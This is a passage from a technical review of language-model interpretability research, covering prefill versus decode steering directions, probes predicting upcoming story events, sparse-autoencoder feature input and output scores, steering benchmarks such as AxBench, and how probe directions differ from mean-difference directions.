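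When the model wrote its answers, the contrast was still clear on some tasks. Removing the decode-estimated directions lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 16.8% to zero, while accuracy was 17.6% with the prefill-estimated ones removed. Removing the decode-estimated directions also lowered accuracy on StrategyQA from 43.8% to 10.5%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Removing the prefill-estimated directions lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and did more damage than removing the decode-estimated ones on the reasoning benchmark LogiQA.

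The appendices contain a more serious conflict. Another pair of multiple-choice runs, on eight benchmarks, again removed both kinds of directions only during decode. Averaging the reported accuracies gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Directions removed | Estimated from decode states | Estimated from prefill states | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | −19.0 | −18.2 | +0.1 |
| 16 | −12.6 | −12.1 | About 0 |

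In these runs, removing the prefill-estimated directions did almost as much damage as removing the decode-estimated ones. Only GSM8K, where the model had to write its answer, showed the large contrast from the main test. Shao and colleagues present the runs as support for their conclusion and don't explain the difference. It could come from where the removal happened. The settings list a warm-up of zero steps, which may mean that the removal began right after the prompt, next to the token that supplied the prefill states. If so, directions from the end of the prompt would matter more there than later on. Until someone resolves the conflict, the near-zero effect in the main table isn't reliable evidence that prefill-estimated directions are unimportant.

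A simple control could separate the possible causes. After the model has answered, researchers could feed the prompt and the saved answer back in one prefill pass, collect the states at the answer's tokens, and estimate the shared directions from those. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include this run. It should give the same subspace and the same damage, apart from rounding. Variations on it would then test the other differences:

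| Source of the states | What differs from the decode states |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, fed back in one pass | Pass |
| A person's answer to the same question, fed in one pass | Pass, author and wording |
| Many tokens from the middle of the prompt | Pass, position and wording |
| The last token of the prompt, as in the published test | Pass, position, wording and number of states |

If the first source worked as well as decode and the last one didn't, researchers could still use prefill to find directions for steering answers, but they would have to run it on answers.

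### Choosing a steering vector

The stage also matters when choosing among known directions. Shao and colleagues collected 260 candidate steering vectors, including 64 SAE features. They ranked the vectors by their performance in prefill tests, and again by their performance in decode tests. They then checked how well each ranking correlated with the vectors' usefulness for steering during decode on new questions.

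| Kind of vector | Number | Correlation for prefill ranking | Correlation for decode ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting examples | 32 | −0.37 | 0.70 |
| Derived from instructions | 64 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| SAE features | 64 | −0.06 | 0.59 |
| Diagnostic directions | 100 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

Picking the most promising SAE features from tests on the prompt (the prefill ranking) worked about as well as picking at random.

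Unsurprisingly, a test that resembles the final use predicts it better. This doesn't mean the features represent something else during the answer, since a vector can have a different effect simply because the software adds it at different tokens. The practical gain was also small. Vectors chosen with the decode ranking raised accuracy by 0.011 on average (about one percentage point), and those chosen with the prefill ranking lowered it by 0.002.

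### Signs of an answer before the model writes it

A model's states before an answer may already contain some of what the answer will say. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an example with rhymes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet, features for possible rhyming words were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Changing those features changed how the second line ended.

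Dong and colleagues (2025) looked at whole responses instead of single words. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Dong's team found that hidden states at the prompt predicted properties of the coming response, such as its length, its number of reasoning steps and the choice of a character in a story.

Jung and colleagues asked how many events ahead such predictions reach in a story. They had four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 stories each, with only the prompt "Write a long story", and saved the hidden states as the models wrote. Another language model then marked the main events, about 12 per story, and labeled each as changing a character's mind, a relationship, the world of the story, or more than one of these. Three people checked 30 of the stories, and a majority accepted 92% of the events.

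The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the end of one event to predict the labels of later events. They measured success with average precision, which is high when a probe ranks the events that have a label above those that don't. A constant guess scores the share of events with that label. For the next event, averaged over the three labels, the results were:

| Model | Average precision | Gain over a constant guess | Gain over the better text-only predictor |
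|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |

All four models' hidden states predicted event types better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead. But anyone who had read the story so far could make some of the same predictions. If two friends have just quarrelled, a change in their relationship is likely soon, whether or not the author has planned it. The two text-only predictors test for this by using a separate model's numerical summary of the same text, without access to the writing model's hidden states. The hidden states did better than both predictors only for the next event. From the second event onward, general expectations about stories explain the results as well as a plan does.

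Even the hidden states' advantage in predicting the next event may have a simpler explanation. The writer's hidden states come from a large model that is computing its own next words, and the text-only predictors may have been too weak. For three of the four models, summaries of only the recent text predicted the next event better than the two main text-only predictors did, although the hidden states still did better.

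To test whether this information affects the story, Jung and colleagues steered the models along the direction the probe used to predict changes in relationships. In OLMo, steering at the second-highest strength raised the share of these events by 17 points in one direction and lowered it by 24 in the other. In Gemma, whose states had given the best predictions, steering in either direction reduced the share at higher strengths, and many of the stories became incoherent. A direction that predicted a future event therefore could not always be used to control it.

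The steering continued through the whole story, so it also can't show that the state at the end of one event determines the next event. Steering with a direction that makes the model write about relationships all the time would give the same result in OLMo.

### Language and content at the last prompt token

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, changed a single hidden state before the answer began. They gave the base model Gemma-3-4B translation prompts ending with the target language's name and a colon. They paired prompts for the same sentence, one in a translation direction the model handled well and one in a direction it handled badly. They then copied the hidden state at the final colon from the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time, and let the model write.

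If the translation improved after the copy, the state could have supplied the sentence's meaning or only a general signal, such as which language to write. To tell these apart, they also copied the state from a different sentence. They scored the outputs with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Copying states had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16, when the successful prompt's target language was English, outputs that should have been in another language switched to English, and the score against the English reference rose by 28.5 points. A state from an unrelated sentence produced exactly the same gain, so the state at this layer makes the model write in English but provides no usable information about the sentence.

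One layer later, the source of the state began to matter. In pairs with the same target language, where no switch was possible, a state from the right sentence raised the translation score by 1.8 points and a state from the wrong one lowered it by 2.4. The change was clearer in a multiple-choice reading test. Copying the state from a version of the question in a language where the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a state from another question, accuracy stayed near 25%, the rate expected from guessing.

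The choice of a particular language other than English came later, at around layer 24. Two other models went through the same order at different depths:

| Model | English | Content | Particular target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Layer 16 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 24 |

All of these layers belong to the computation for one token, before the model has written anything. Qian and Scherrer changed the language or content of the output by replacing a single prefill state at the end of the prompt. In Shao and colleagues' main test, removing 48 shared directions during prefill had no effect. The difference is less puzzling given that Qian and Scherrer replaced the whole state with a meaningful one, while Shao and colleagues deleted only a small part of it.

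SAE features explained only part of this. Qian and Scherrer found that the 50 most relevant features could reproduce 80% of the average difference between successful and failing states at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the switch to English takes effect. When they added features for English and removed features for the other language, the share of outputs in English stayed at 0% to 5%. Copying the full state raised it to between 76% and 97%.

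For closely related languages, such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, the features reproduced 91% to 95% of the difference at layers 24 and 25 but didn't change the output language. Copying the entire state changed it in only 6% to 7% of cases, so a few features could hardly have done better. The information that decides between such languages may act through other tokens, such as those in the example translations earlier in the prompt. A feature can clearly mark a language at the last prompt token without setting the output language there.

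These negative results also depend on how well the dictionary reconstructs the state at the last prompt token. One measure of fit is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error's length to the state's length. At that token, it was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma's dictionaries, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen's and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama's. At the lowest value, the error is about three quarters as long as the state. Qian and Scherrer don't give matching figures for other tokens, so the poor fit may not be specific to this position. But a dictionary learns from all the tokens in its training text, and tokens just before an answer are a tiny share of them, so it could fit them less well. Researchers who look for features there should check the fit at that token rather than rely on an average over the corpus.

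### What the model has settled before it starts

A model's hidden state before it answers can contain what the prompt already implies, or a choice that the prompt left open. In translation, the prompt fixes the language and the meaning. Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026), in *Autoregressive Mosaics*, left more open by asking eight text-only models to write short programs that draw pictures on a 24-by-24 grid. The prompts named an object but not where each part should go. Using probes, they found a rough layout in the hidden states before the models wrote any code, but it reflected only what the prompt implied. As the models wrote, their states tracked the picture drawn so far.

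Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models build the picture step by step rather than carrying out a fixed plan. G. and Lindsey's chat model, by contrast, seemed to settle on a topic before its first word. The two results are compatible, because a model could make the single decision of which food to name before it starts writing, but leave the many decisions about where to place the parts of a picture until it reaches each part.

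A model also does not necessarily compute early information for later use. Jung and colleagues draw on a distinction between pre-caching, in which the model computes something now because it will need it later, and breadcrumbs, which are information that helps with the current token and happens to be useful later too. At the end of a scene full of anger, for example, a feature for conflict may help the model choose the next word. A probe could use the same feature to predict a broken friendship three events later, even though the model computed nothing in preparation for that event.

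### Reading also produces early activity

A model also predicts upcoming text while it reads, so a feature being active before its word appears doesn't by itself show that the model is writing. Suppose a feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break after a line ending in "grab it". It will be equally active whether the model or a person wrote that line, as long as the earlier text is the same.

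After this feature activates, the model's predictions come true more often when it writes than when it reads, because the software picks the next words from those predictions. Suppose that when the feature is active, the model ends its own line with "rabbit" 80% of the time, while human poets do so 30% of the time. A probe that reads the feature at the line break would then predict the ending much better in the model's poems than in people's.

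High accuracy on a model's own output is therefore weak evidence that a feature is specific to writing. Jung and colleagues could test this with their existing stories by giving each model the other three models' stories and running the same probes. If Gemma's states predicted the next event in OLMo's stories as well as in Gemma's own, the probes would be detecting general expectations about stories. If the predictions were better for Gemma's own stories, its states would contain information about how Gemma tends to continue a story. Repeating the test with human stories would show how far those expectations extend to human authors.

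Early activity can also make a feature's label incomplete. If the passages given to an explainer stop at the activating token, they don't include the rhyming word that the feature helps produce. A feature for a coming "rabbit" might then be labeled "line breaks in poems", which correctly describes where it fires but omits the rhyme.

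## Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

A feature labeled "baseball" because it activates on text about baseball doesn't necessarily make a model write about baseball. Early studies reported features that both responded to a concept and produced it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the text of Amazon reviews. One unit's value tracked whether the review so far was positive or negative. When they fixed that value while the network wrote, the reviews were positive or negative to match.

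Templeton and colleagues reported a similar result for Claude 3 Sonnet. When they forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature on, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge. These examples suggested that researchers could label a feature from the text that activates it, then use it to control what the model writes.

A few striking examples don't show how common such features are, though. In *Evaluating Feature Steering*, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues (2024), also at Anthropic, found that the contexts that activated a feature often didn't predict the effect of steering it.

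### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measured how often the two roles coincide. For each feature, they apply the logit lens to the decoder direction and keep the 20 highest-ranked tokens, a list they call $\ell$. The input score compares this list with the tokens that activate the feature. They collect 20 to 100 sentences that activate it strongly, take the most strongly activating token from each to form a set $T$, and calculate the fraction that are on the list:

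$$S_{\mathrm{in}}=\frac{|\{t\in T: t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score compares the list with what the model predicts when they amplify the feature. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. Of the tokens on the list, let $\ell^*$ be the one the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and probability $p$. Then

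$$P=\Big(1-\frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\Big)\,p(\ell^*),\qquad S_{\mathrm{out}}=P_{\text{amplified}}-P_{\text{normal}}$$

The rank term has little effect because Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability in this formula. On a neutral prompt, the output score is therefore close to the probability that amplification gives to a single token on the list.

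Two features from Gemma 2 show the contrast:

| | "Primary" feature, layer 8 | "Hair" feature, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Top logit lens tokens | Spellings of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.82 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.81 |
| Text after "She saw a", with strong amplification | "school" over and over | "hair" over and over |

Amplifying the "primary" feature made the model write "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The later layers seem to have treated the feature as a sign that the word was already in the text. With the "hair" feature at a more moderate strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

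The "hair" feature's input score of 0 means that the tokens that activate it most aren't forms of "hair". The feature could still activate when the model is only reading, for example on a phrase like "her long blonde", where "hair" is a likely next word.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both.

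Few features had both high input scores and high output scores, and even those often behaved like input features. One with "contact" at the top of its list had an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses", which often follows "contact" and also appeared near the bottom of the list. This counted as a success in the output score, although the model wrote a continuation of the concept and not the concept itself.

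To test whether the output score helps with steering, they had the models continue 50 neutral openings for 20 tokens and counted how many tokens came from the feature's list. The count averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random instead made no significant difference. Some of the gain is expected because the output score and this count use the same list of tokens.

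### What the logit lens leaves out

A feature that makes a model's writing more formal might slightly raise the probability of thousands of words. Its output score could be near zero, because the score depends on one token from a list of 20. The logit lens also skips the later layers, so the list can miss effects those layers produce.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features' connections to the rest of the model directly from the weights, without running any text. They compare each feature's encoder and decoder vectors with the vocabulary:

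$$l_E=W_E\,w_{\mathrm{enc}},\qquad l_U=W_{\mathrm{unembed}}^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(w_{\mathrm{dec}})$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into the model's first vectors. High values in $l_E$ indicate tokens that should activate the feature, and high values in $l_U$ indicate tokens it should promote. The second formula is the logit lens. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are close in spelling and in the model's representation, and if a few tokens dominate its scores.

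In Llama 3.1 8B, the two comparisons picked out features at opposite ends of the network. Almost no early-layer features promoted a coherent group of tokens, but by the last layer more than half did. Features that recognised a coherent group were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. (The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, but the overall pattern held when they varied these cut-offs.)

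In Gemma 2, both comparisons instead found many semantic features in the early and late layers and fewer in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores, while Llama uses separate matrices. In an early layer of Gemma, the logit lens can therefore list the tokens a feature responds to, even if the feature doesn't make the model write them.

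This matters for the input score, which depends on the logit lens listing the tokens that activate a feature. Arad and colleagues used only Gemma models. In Llama's early layers, the score would probably miss many features that respond to particular tokens, because their logit lens lists would make little sense. Comparing activating tokens with $l_E$ would be a better test there.

Liu and Deng also tested their predictions by removing features. In each layer they tested, they removed each of up to 100 features that promoted coherent tokens, using the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of the token it promoted most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model. When they instead removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent tokens, the median change was only 0.02 to 0.13. The logit lens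 therefore identifies a real effect for these features, at least on text that activates them strongly.

Other features affect which tokens the model attends to. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the next layer's query and key matrices to find features that should focus a token's attention on a few targets. Removing one of these features changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For features that should attract attention to their own token, the median ratios were 9 to 37.

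These features might explain part of the gap Arad and colleagues found in the middle layers, since features' connections to attention were strongest in the middle of the models Liu and Deng tested. A feature that directs attention to an earlier name could have input and output scores near zero and still be essential for writing that name correctly.

### Labels based on a feature's effects

Because activating examples can fail to show a feature's effect, Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed giving the explainer information about outputs. In one version, the explainer receives the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest. In another, they amplify the feature on a set of prompts and give the explainer the tokens whose scores rise most. The first version takes less compute, while the second includes effects that pass through later layers.

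Each label was tested in two ways. In the first test, another model wrote text that fit the label, to see whether the feature activated on it. In the second, a judge tried to match the label to text produced by steering the feature. Labels based on activating examples generally did better on the first test, and those based on outputs did better on the second. Combining both kinds of information gave the best results overall. For example, the feature described earlier activates on business competition and promotes words about war, so a label that covered only one of these would be incomplete.

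Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses a similar idea in its "say X" labels. The researchers draw attribution graphs, which estimate how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the next token. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph includes features for Texas and for capitals, along with two features that the researchers labeled "say a capital" and "say Austin" because of the tokens they promote. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

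In this example, some features represent the concept in the question and others push the model toward the answer. But "say Austin", like the earlier "rabbit" feature, would be just as active if the model were only reading. The graphs come from an approximate copy of the model and each covers a single prompt, so they don't show whether a "say X" feature has the same effect elsewhere.

### The effects of one feature in many contexts

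Whether a feature's effect stays the same across contexts is what Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, set out to measure. They used Gemma 2 2B and three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, after layer 12. For a context $c$, they run the later layers on the SAE's normal reconstruction $\bar h$ and again on a reconstruction without feature $j$:

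$$\Delta_j^{(c)}=\phi_c(\bar h\ \text{without}\ j)-\phi_c(\bar h)$$

The function $\phi_c$ stands for the rest of the model and gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Both runs contain the SAE's reconstruction error, so the difference comes only from removing the feature. They repeat this in up to 64 contexts and ask whether the changes point in the same direction. One of their measures is the average cosine between pairs:

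$$C_j=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne k}\cos\!\big(\Delta_j^{(i)},\Delta_j^{(k)}\big)$$

Suppose a model's vocabulary is "apple", "car" and "ring", and one feature helps it copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing the feature changes the three words' scores by (−2, 0, 0) when the copied word is "apple", (0, −2, 0) when it is "car" and (0, 0, −2) when it is "ring". The pairwise cosines between these changes are all zero, so $C_j=0$, even though the feature has the same function each time. Removing a feature that always promotes "apple" might instead change the scores by (−3, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), which gives $C_j=1$. Steering toward a word with a fixed direction is likely to work reliably only for the second feature.

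Hoang and colleagues looked for both types, which they call value-like and pointer-like. Value-like features are tied to stable information, such as which country a city is in, while pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. To find value-like features, they trained a mask to select features that could change the country a model gives for a city. To find pointer-like features, they kept features that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying random words, applying made-up rules and translating single words.

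Removing the pointer-like features lowered accuracy on these tasks, but by very different amounts. In one test, the model had to find certain words in a prompt and give the label assigned to them. Removing nine of the features from one of the SAEs cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine equally active features left it at 93.6% on average. On the copying task with another SAE, accuracy fell only to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the comparison.

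Very few features of either type had a consistent effect on the output. Of the 239 pointer-like features (counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared), three changed token scores in a single consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of the remaining 233 were diffuse or fit none of the patterns tested.

Of the 10,632 value-like features active in enough contexts to analyse, only 25 had one consistent direction. But in 14% to 36% of the features analysed, depending on the SAE, the effects had some low-dimensional structure. A feature related to France might lower the score of "France" in one prompt and affect the scores of languages in another.

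Hoang and colleagues conclude that fixed steering directions are the exception. That may be too general, because all their features come from layer 12 of a 26-layer model. Arad and colleagues found few features with high output scores at that depth and many more in later layers, where fewer computations remain to change a feature's effect. The cosine also covers the entire vocabulary, so it can fall when a feature's effect changes only on tokens the model would never choose. Repeating the test near the last layer, on likely tokens only, would show how much of the inconsistency remains.

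### Steering at different strengths

A feature's apparent effect can also depend on how strongly researchers steer with it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) criticize the common practice of checking a label by steering one feature at one strength. They test many strengths and compare single features with groups of features and with random directions.

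They found their features by collecting the models' answers to questions such as "what fascinates you?", feeding those answers back into the models, and recording which features were active. The labels therefore came from text the models had written, so a difference between human text and model text can't explain a mismatch between a label and its feature's effect.

One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active on statements like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labeled it as an AI disclaimer. They then steered the model with it on questions about its identity and measured how often its answers contained a disclaimer:

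| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding more of the direction made disclaimers less common. At +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a philosopher contemplating itself. The paper's interpretation is that the label describes when the feature is normally active but not the direction's full effect.

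However, much of the steered text was poor. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A strength of 500 is about 60% of the length of a typical hidden state in the model's answers. So the result could partly reflect damage from pushing the hidden state far outside its normal range.

A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner text, with a vocabulary almost as varied as before. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The drop in disclaimers is expected, because the researchers subtracted the direction of a disclaimer feature. SAE features also can't have negative activations, so the "we" voice may be weak evidence of what the feature does when it is active. The Gemma result therefore contradicts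 its feature's label less directly than the Qwen result does, though its text is easier to trust.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran a screening rule, fixed in advance, on the 50 features most associated with Qwen's introspective answers. It flagged one, which they rejected after reading the text. They don't claim that such switches are common, but the rule also missed the original disclaimer feature, so the result doesn't establish that switches are rare.

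Testing features one at a time can also miss what they do as a group. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features at a strength of −500 left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. When the researchers suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 outputs kept the layout of a recipe but had meaningless codes in place of amounts. The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 outputs with random directions that distorted the hidden state by about the same amount, and in none of 360 outputs with five other groups of three features, although those groups caused other damage. The model may be able to write normally with any one of the three missing, so removing them individually could make each look unimportant.

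Standard checks for broken text missed much of this damage. They detect only very short answers or a word repeated many times in a row, and on Qwen they missed some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Text that keeps repeating phrases about philosophy could therefore be counted as successful steering.

### The dispute over steering with SAE features

The best-known evidence against steering with SAEs comes from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares steering methods. The model answers ordinary instructions while each method tries to bring in a given concept. A judge model rates the answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

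$$\text{score}=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes it zero. Just repeating the concept therefore doesn't earn a good score.

Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE part of the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
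| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labeled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

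The nearly threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered features with AxBench's published scores. In their own runs, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest came from other differences between the two studies, which Arad and colleagues suggest could include the choice of instructions or instability in the judge's ratings.

Filtering also changes which concepts are in the test. AxBench assigns one feature to each concept, so discarding a feature discards its concept too. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to score LoRA and the others on the remaining concepts alone. The output score still helps predict which features will steer well, but it doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded concepts.

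Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with clearer features also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a judge could use a feature's description to predict when it activates, and steering by the AxBench score. They compared the two measures with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of SAE pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

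The result was $\tau=0.298$, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features per token ($\tau=0.54$), and there was no clear link in those with 520 or more. But these numbers compare whole SAEs, and an SAE could have a high average on both measures even if its clearest features weren't the ones that steered well.

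Wang and colleagues also propose a way to choose features that doesn't use the logit lens. They amplify a feature and measure how much the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens change:

$$C_k=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j,\qquad \Delta C_k=C_k^{\text{amplified}}-C_k^{\text{normal}}$$

They treat a lower $C_k$ as greater confidence, which isn't always right. When the probabilities of two tokens go from 50–50 to 90–10, the prediction becomes more certain, but $C_2$ rises from 0.69 to 1.20. This doesn't affect which features they choose, because they rank features by the size of the change in $C_k$ and ignore its sign.

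They report that this method improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over choosing features by output score. Among the features it selected, interpretability and steering were no longer associated. Part of the improvement may come from trying several groups of high-ranking features and keeping the best group for each SAE. A fair comparison would allow the same number of tries when choosing features by output score.

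Jørgensen and Hansen reported a more favourable result for SAEs in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They suspected that the labels were a large part of the problem. AxBench had used Neuronpedia labels, which are based on examples that activate each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball". For every feature, they recorded how often it fired in each post and found the tag that this frequency predicted best. After removing rare tags and features with output scores below 0.001, they kept the 50 best matches.

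On Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way steered about as well as AxBench's published LoRA result for several of the forums, and much better than its published SAE result. The title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but these features did worse than the simplest one, prompting the model to mention the concept.

The comparison with LoRA isn't direct either. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on their own concepts, and those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels. They chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench, they say, used one for all features. They also started from features that matched some tag well. A user of AxBench starts from a concept and has to find a feature for it, which is harder if the SAE has no good one.

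Still, one of their checks suggests that the two roles coincide more often than the earlier scores implied. Removing the output-score filter made little difference to steering, so matching features to tags by activation alone found many that also produced the topic. This is compatible with Arad and colleagues' finding that features rarely score high on both measures, because their input score requires the activating tokens to match the promoted tokens, while the tag method only requires the feature to be active in posts on the topic. A feature that fires on "pitcher" and "inning" and promotes "baseball" could have an input score of zero and still match the tag very well.

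As with the bridge feature, successful steering doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature when it writes about the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also generated answers by asking the model to include each topic. They could feed those answers back to the model and check whether the matching feature is active, particularly just before the words about baseball. They could then remove the feature while the model writes and see whether it can still discuss the topic.

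## Directions that detect a behaviour and directions that cause it

An SAE finds features without a behaviour being specified in advance. Researchers who already have a behaviour in mind usually compute a direction from texts that show it and texts that don't, then use that direction to detect the behaviour or to steer the model toward it. As with SAE features, a direction that works for detection may not work for steering, and vice versa. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe that predicted from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be correct, but steering along probe-derived directions didn't improve the answers.

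Some recent studies report that the direction used to detect a behaviour is nearly perpendicular to the direction used to steer it. But the two directions often come from different formulas, different texts or both, and either difference alone can create a wide angle. If the directions were still nearly perpendicular for one concept in one set of texts, it could mean that models register a behaviour along one direction and produce it along another.

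### Two ways to get a direction from labeled text

The simpler method averages the hidden states for texts with the behaviour, $\mu_1$, and for texts without it, $\mu_0$, and subtracts:

$$\Delta\mu=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

The other method trains a probe with weights $w$ to separate the two classes. If the hidden states in both classes follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear probe points along

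$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The covariance matrix records how much each number in the hidden state varies within a class and which numbers vary together. The probe takes this variation into account, but the mean difference does not.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the behaviour affects only the first:

$$\Delta\mu=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

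The off-diagonal 0.9 means that the two numbers usually rise and fall together. Multiplying $\Delta\mu$ by the inverse of $\Sigma$ gives a probe along (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees from the mean difference. The second number contains none of the signal, but subtracting it from the first removes noise that the two share.

| Direction | Gap between class averages | Spread within each class | AUROC |
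|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Probe (1, −0.9) | 1 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

AUROC is the chance that a random text with the behaviour scores higher than a random text without it. The probe detects the behaviour much better, even though there is only one signal.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain imaging in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. A classifier can put a large weight on a measurement unrelated to the condition it detects, because the measurement helps cancel noise. They correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example, $\Sigma$ times (1, −0.9) is (0.19, 0), which points along the mean difference again.

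Which direction steers better depends on what the later layers use. If they use only the first number, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes it by 1, while an equal push along the probe changes it by 0.74 and also lowers the second number by 0.67. But if the later layers cancel the noise by computing the first number minus 0.9 times the second, the push along the mean difference changes the result by 1 and the push along the probe changes it by 1.35, so the probe steers better. Researchers can't tell from the labeled texts which case applies, so they have to steer the model and measure the result.

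### Why the ordinary angle may be the wrong measure

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, question whether the ordinary angle between such directions means anything. A token's score is $u\cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final vector and $u$ is the token's row in the output matrix. If someone transformed every final vector with an invertible matrix $A$, and every row with its inverse transpose, all the scores would stay the same:

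$$(A^{-\top}u)\cdot(Ah)=u\cdot h$$

The model would write the same text, but the angles between directions could be very different. A steering direction is a change in $h$, so it transforms with $A$. A probe multiplies $h$, as the rows do, so it transforms with $A^{-\top}$.

In the two-number example, if we record the second number on a scale ten times smaller, the probe's weight on it must be ten times larger to give the same scores. The probe is then (1, −9) and the mean difference is still (1, 0), so the angle between them is 84 degrees. On a scale ten times larger, the angle is 5 degrees. The probe detects equally well at all three scales, including the original.

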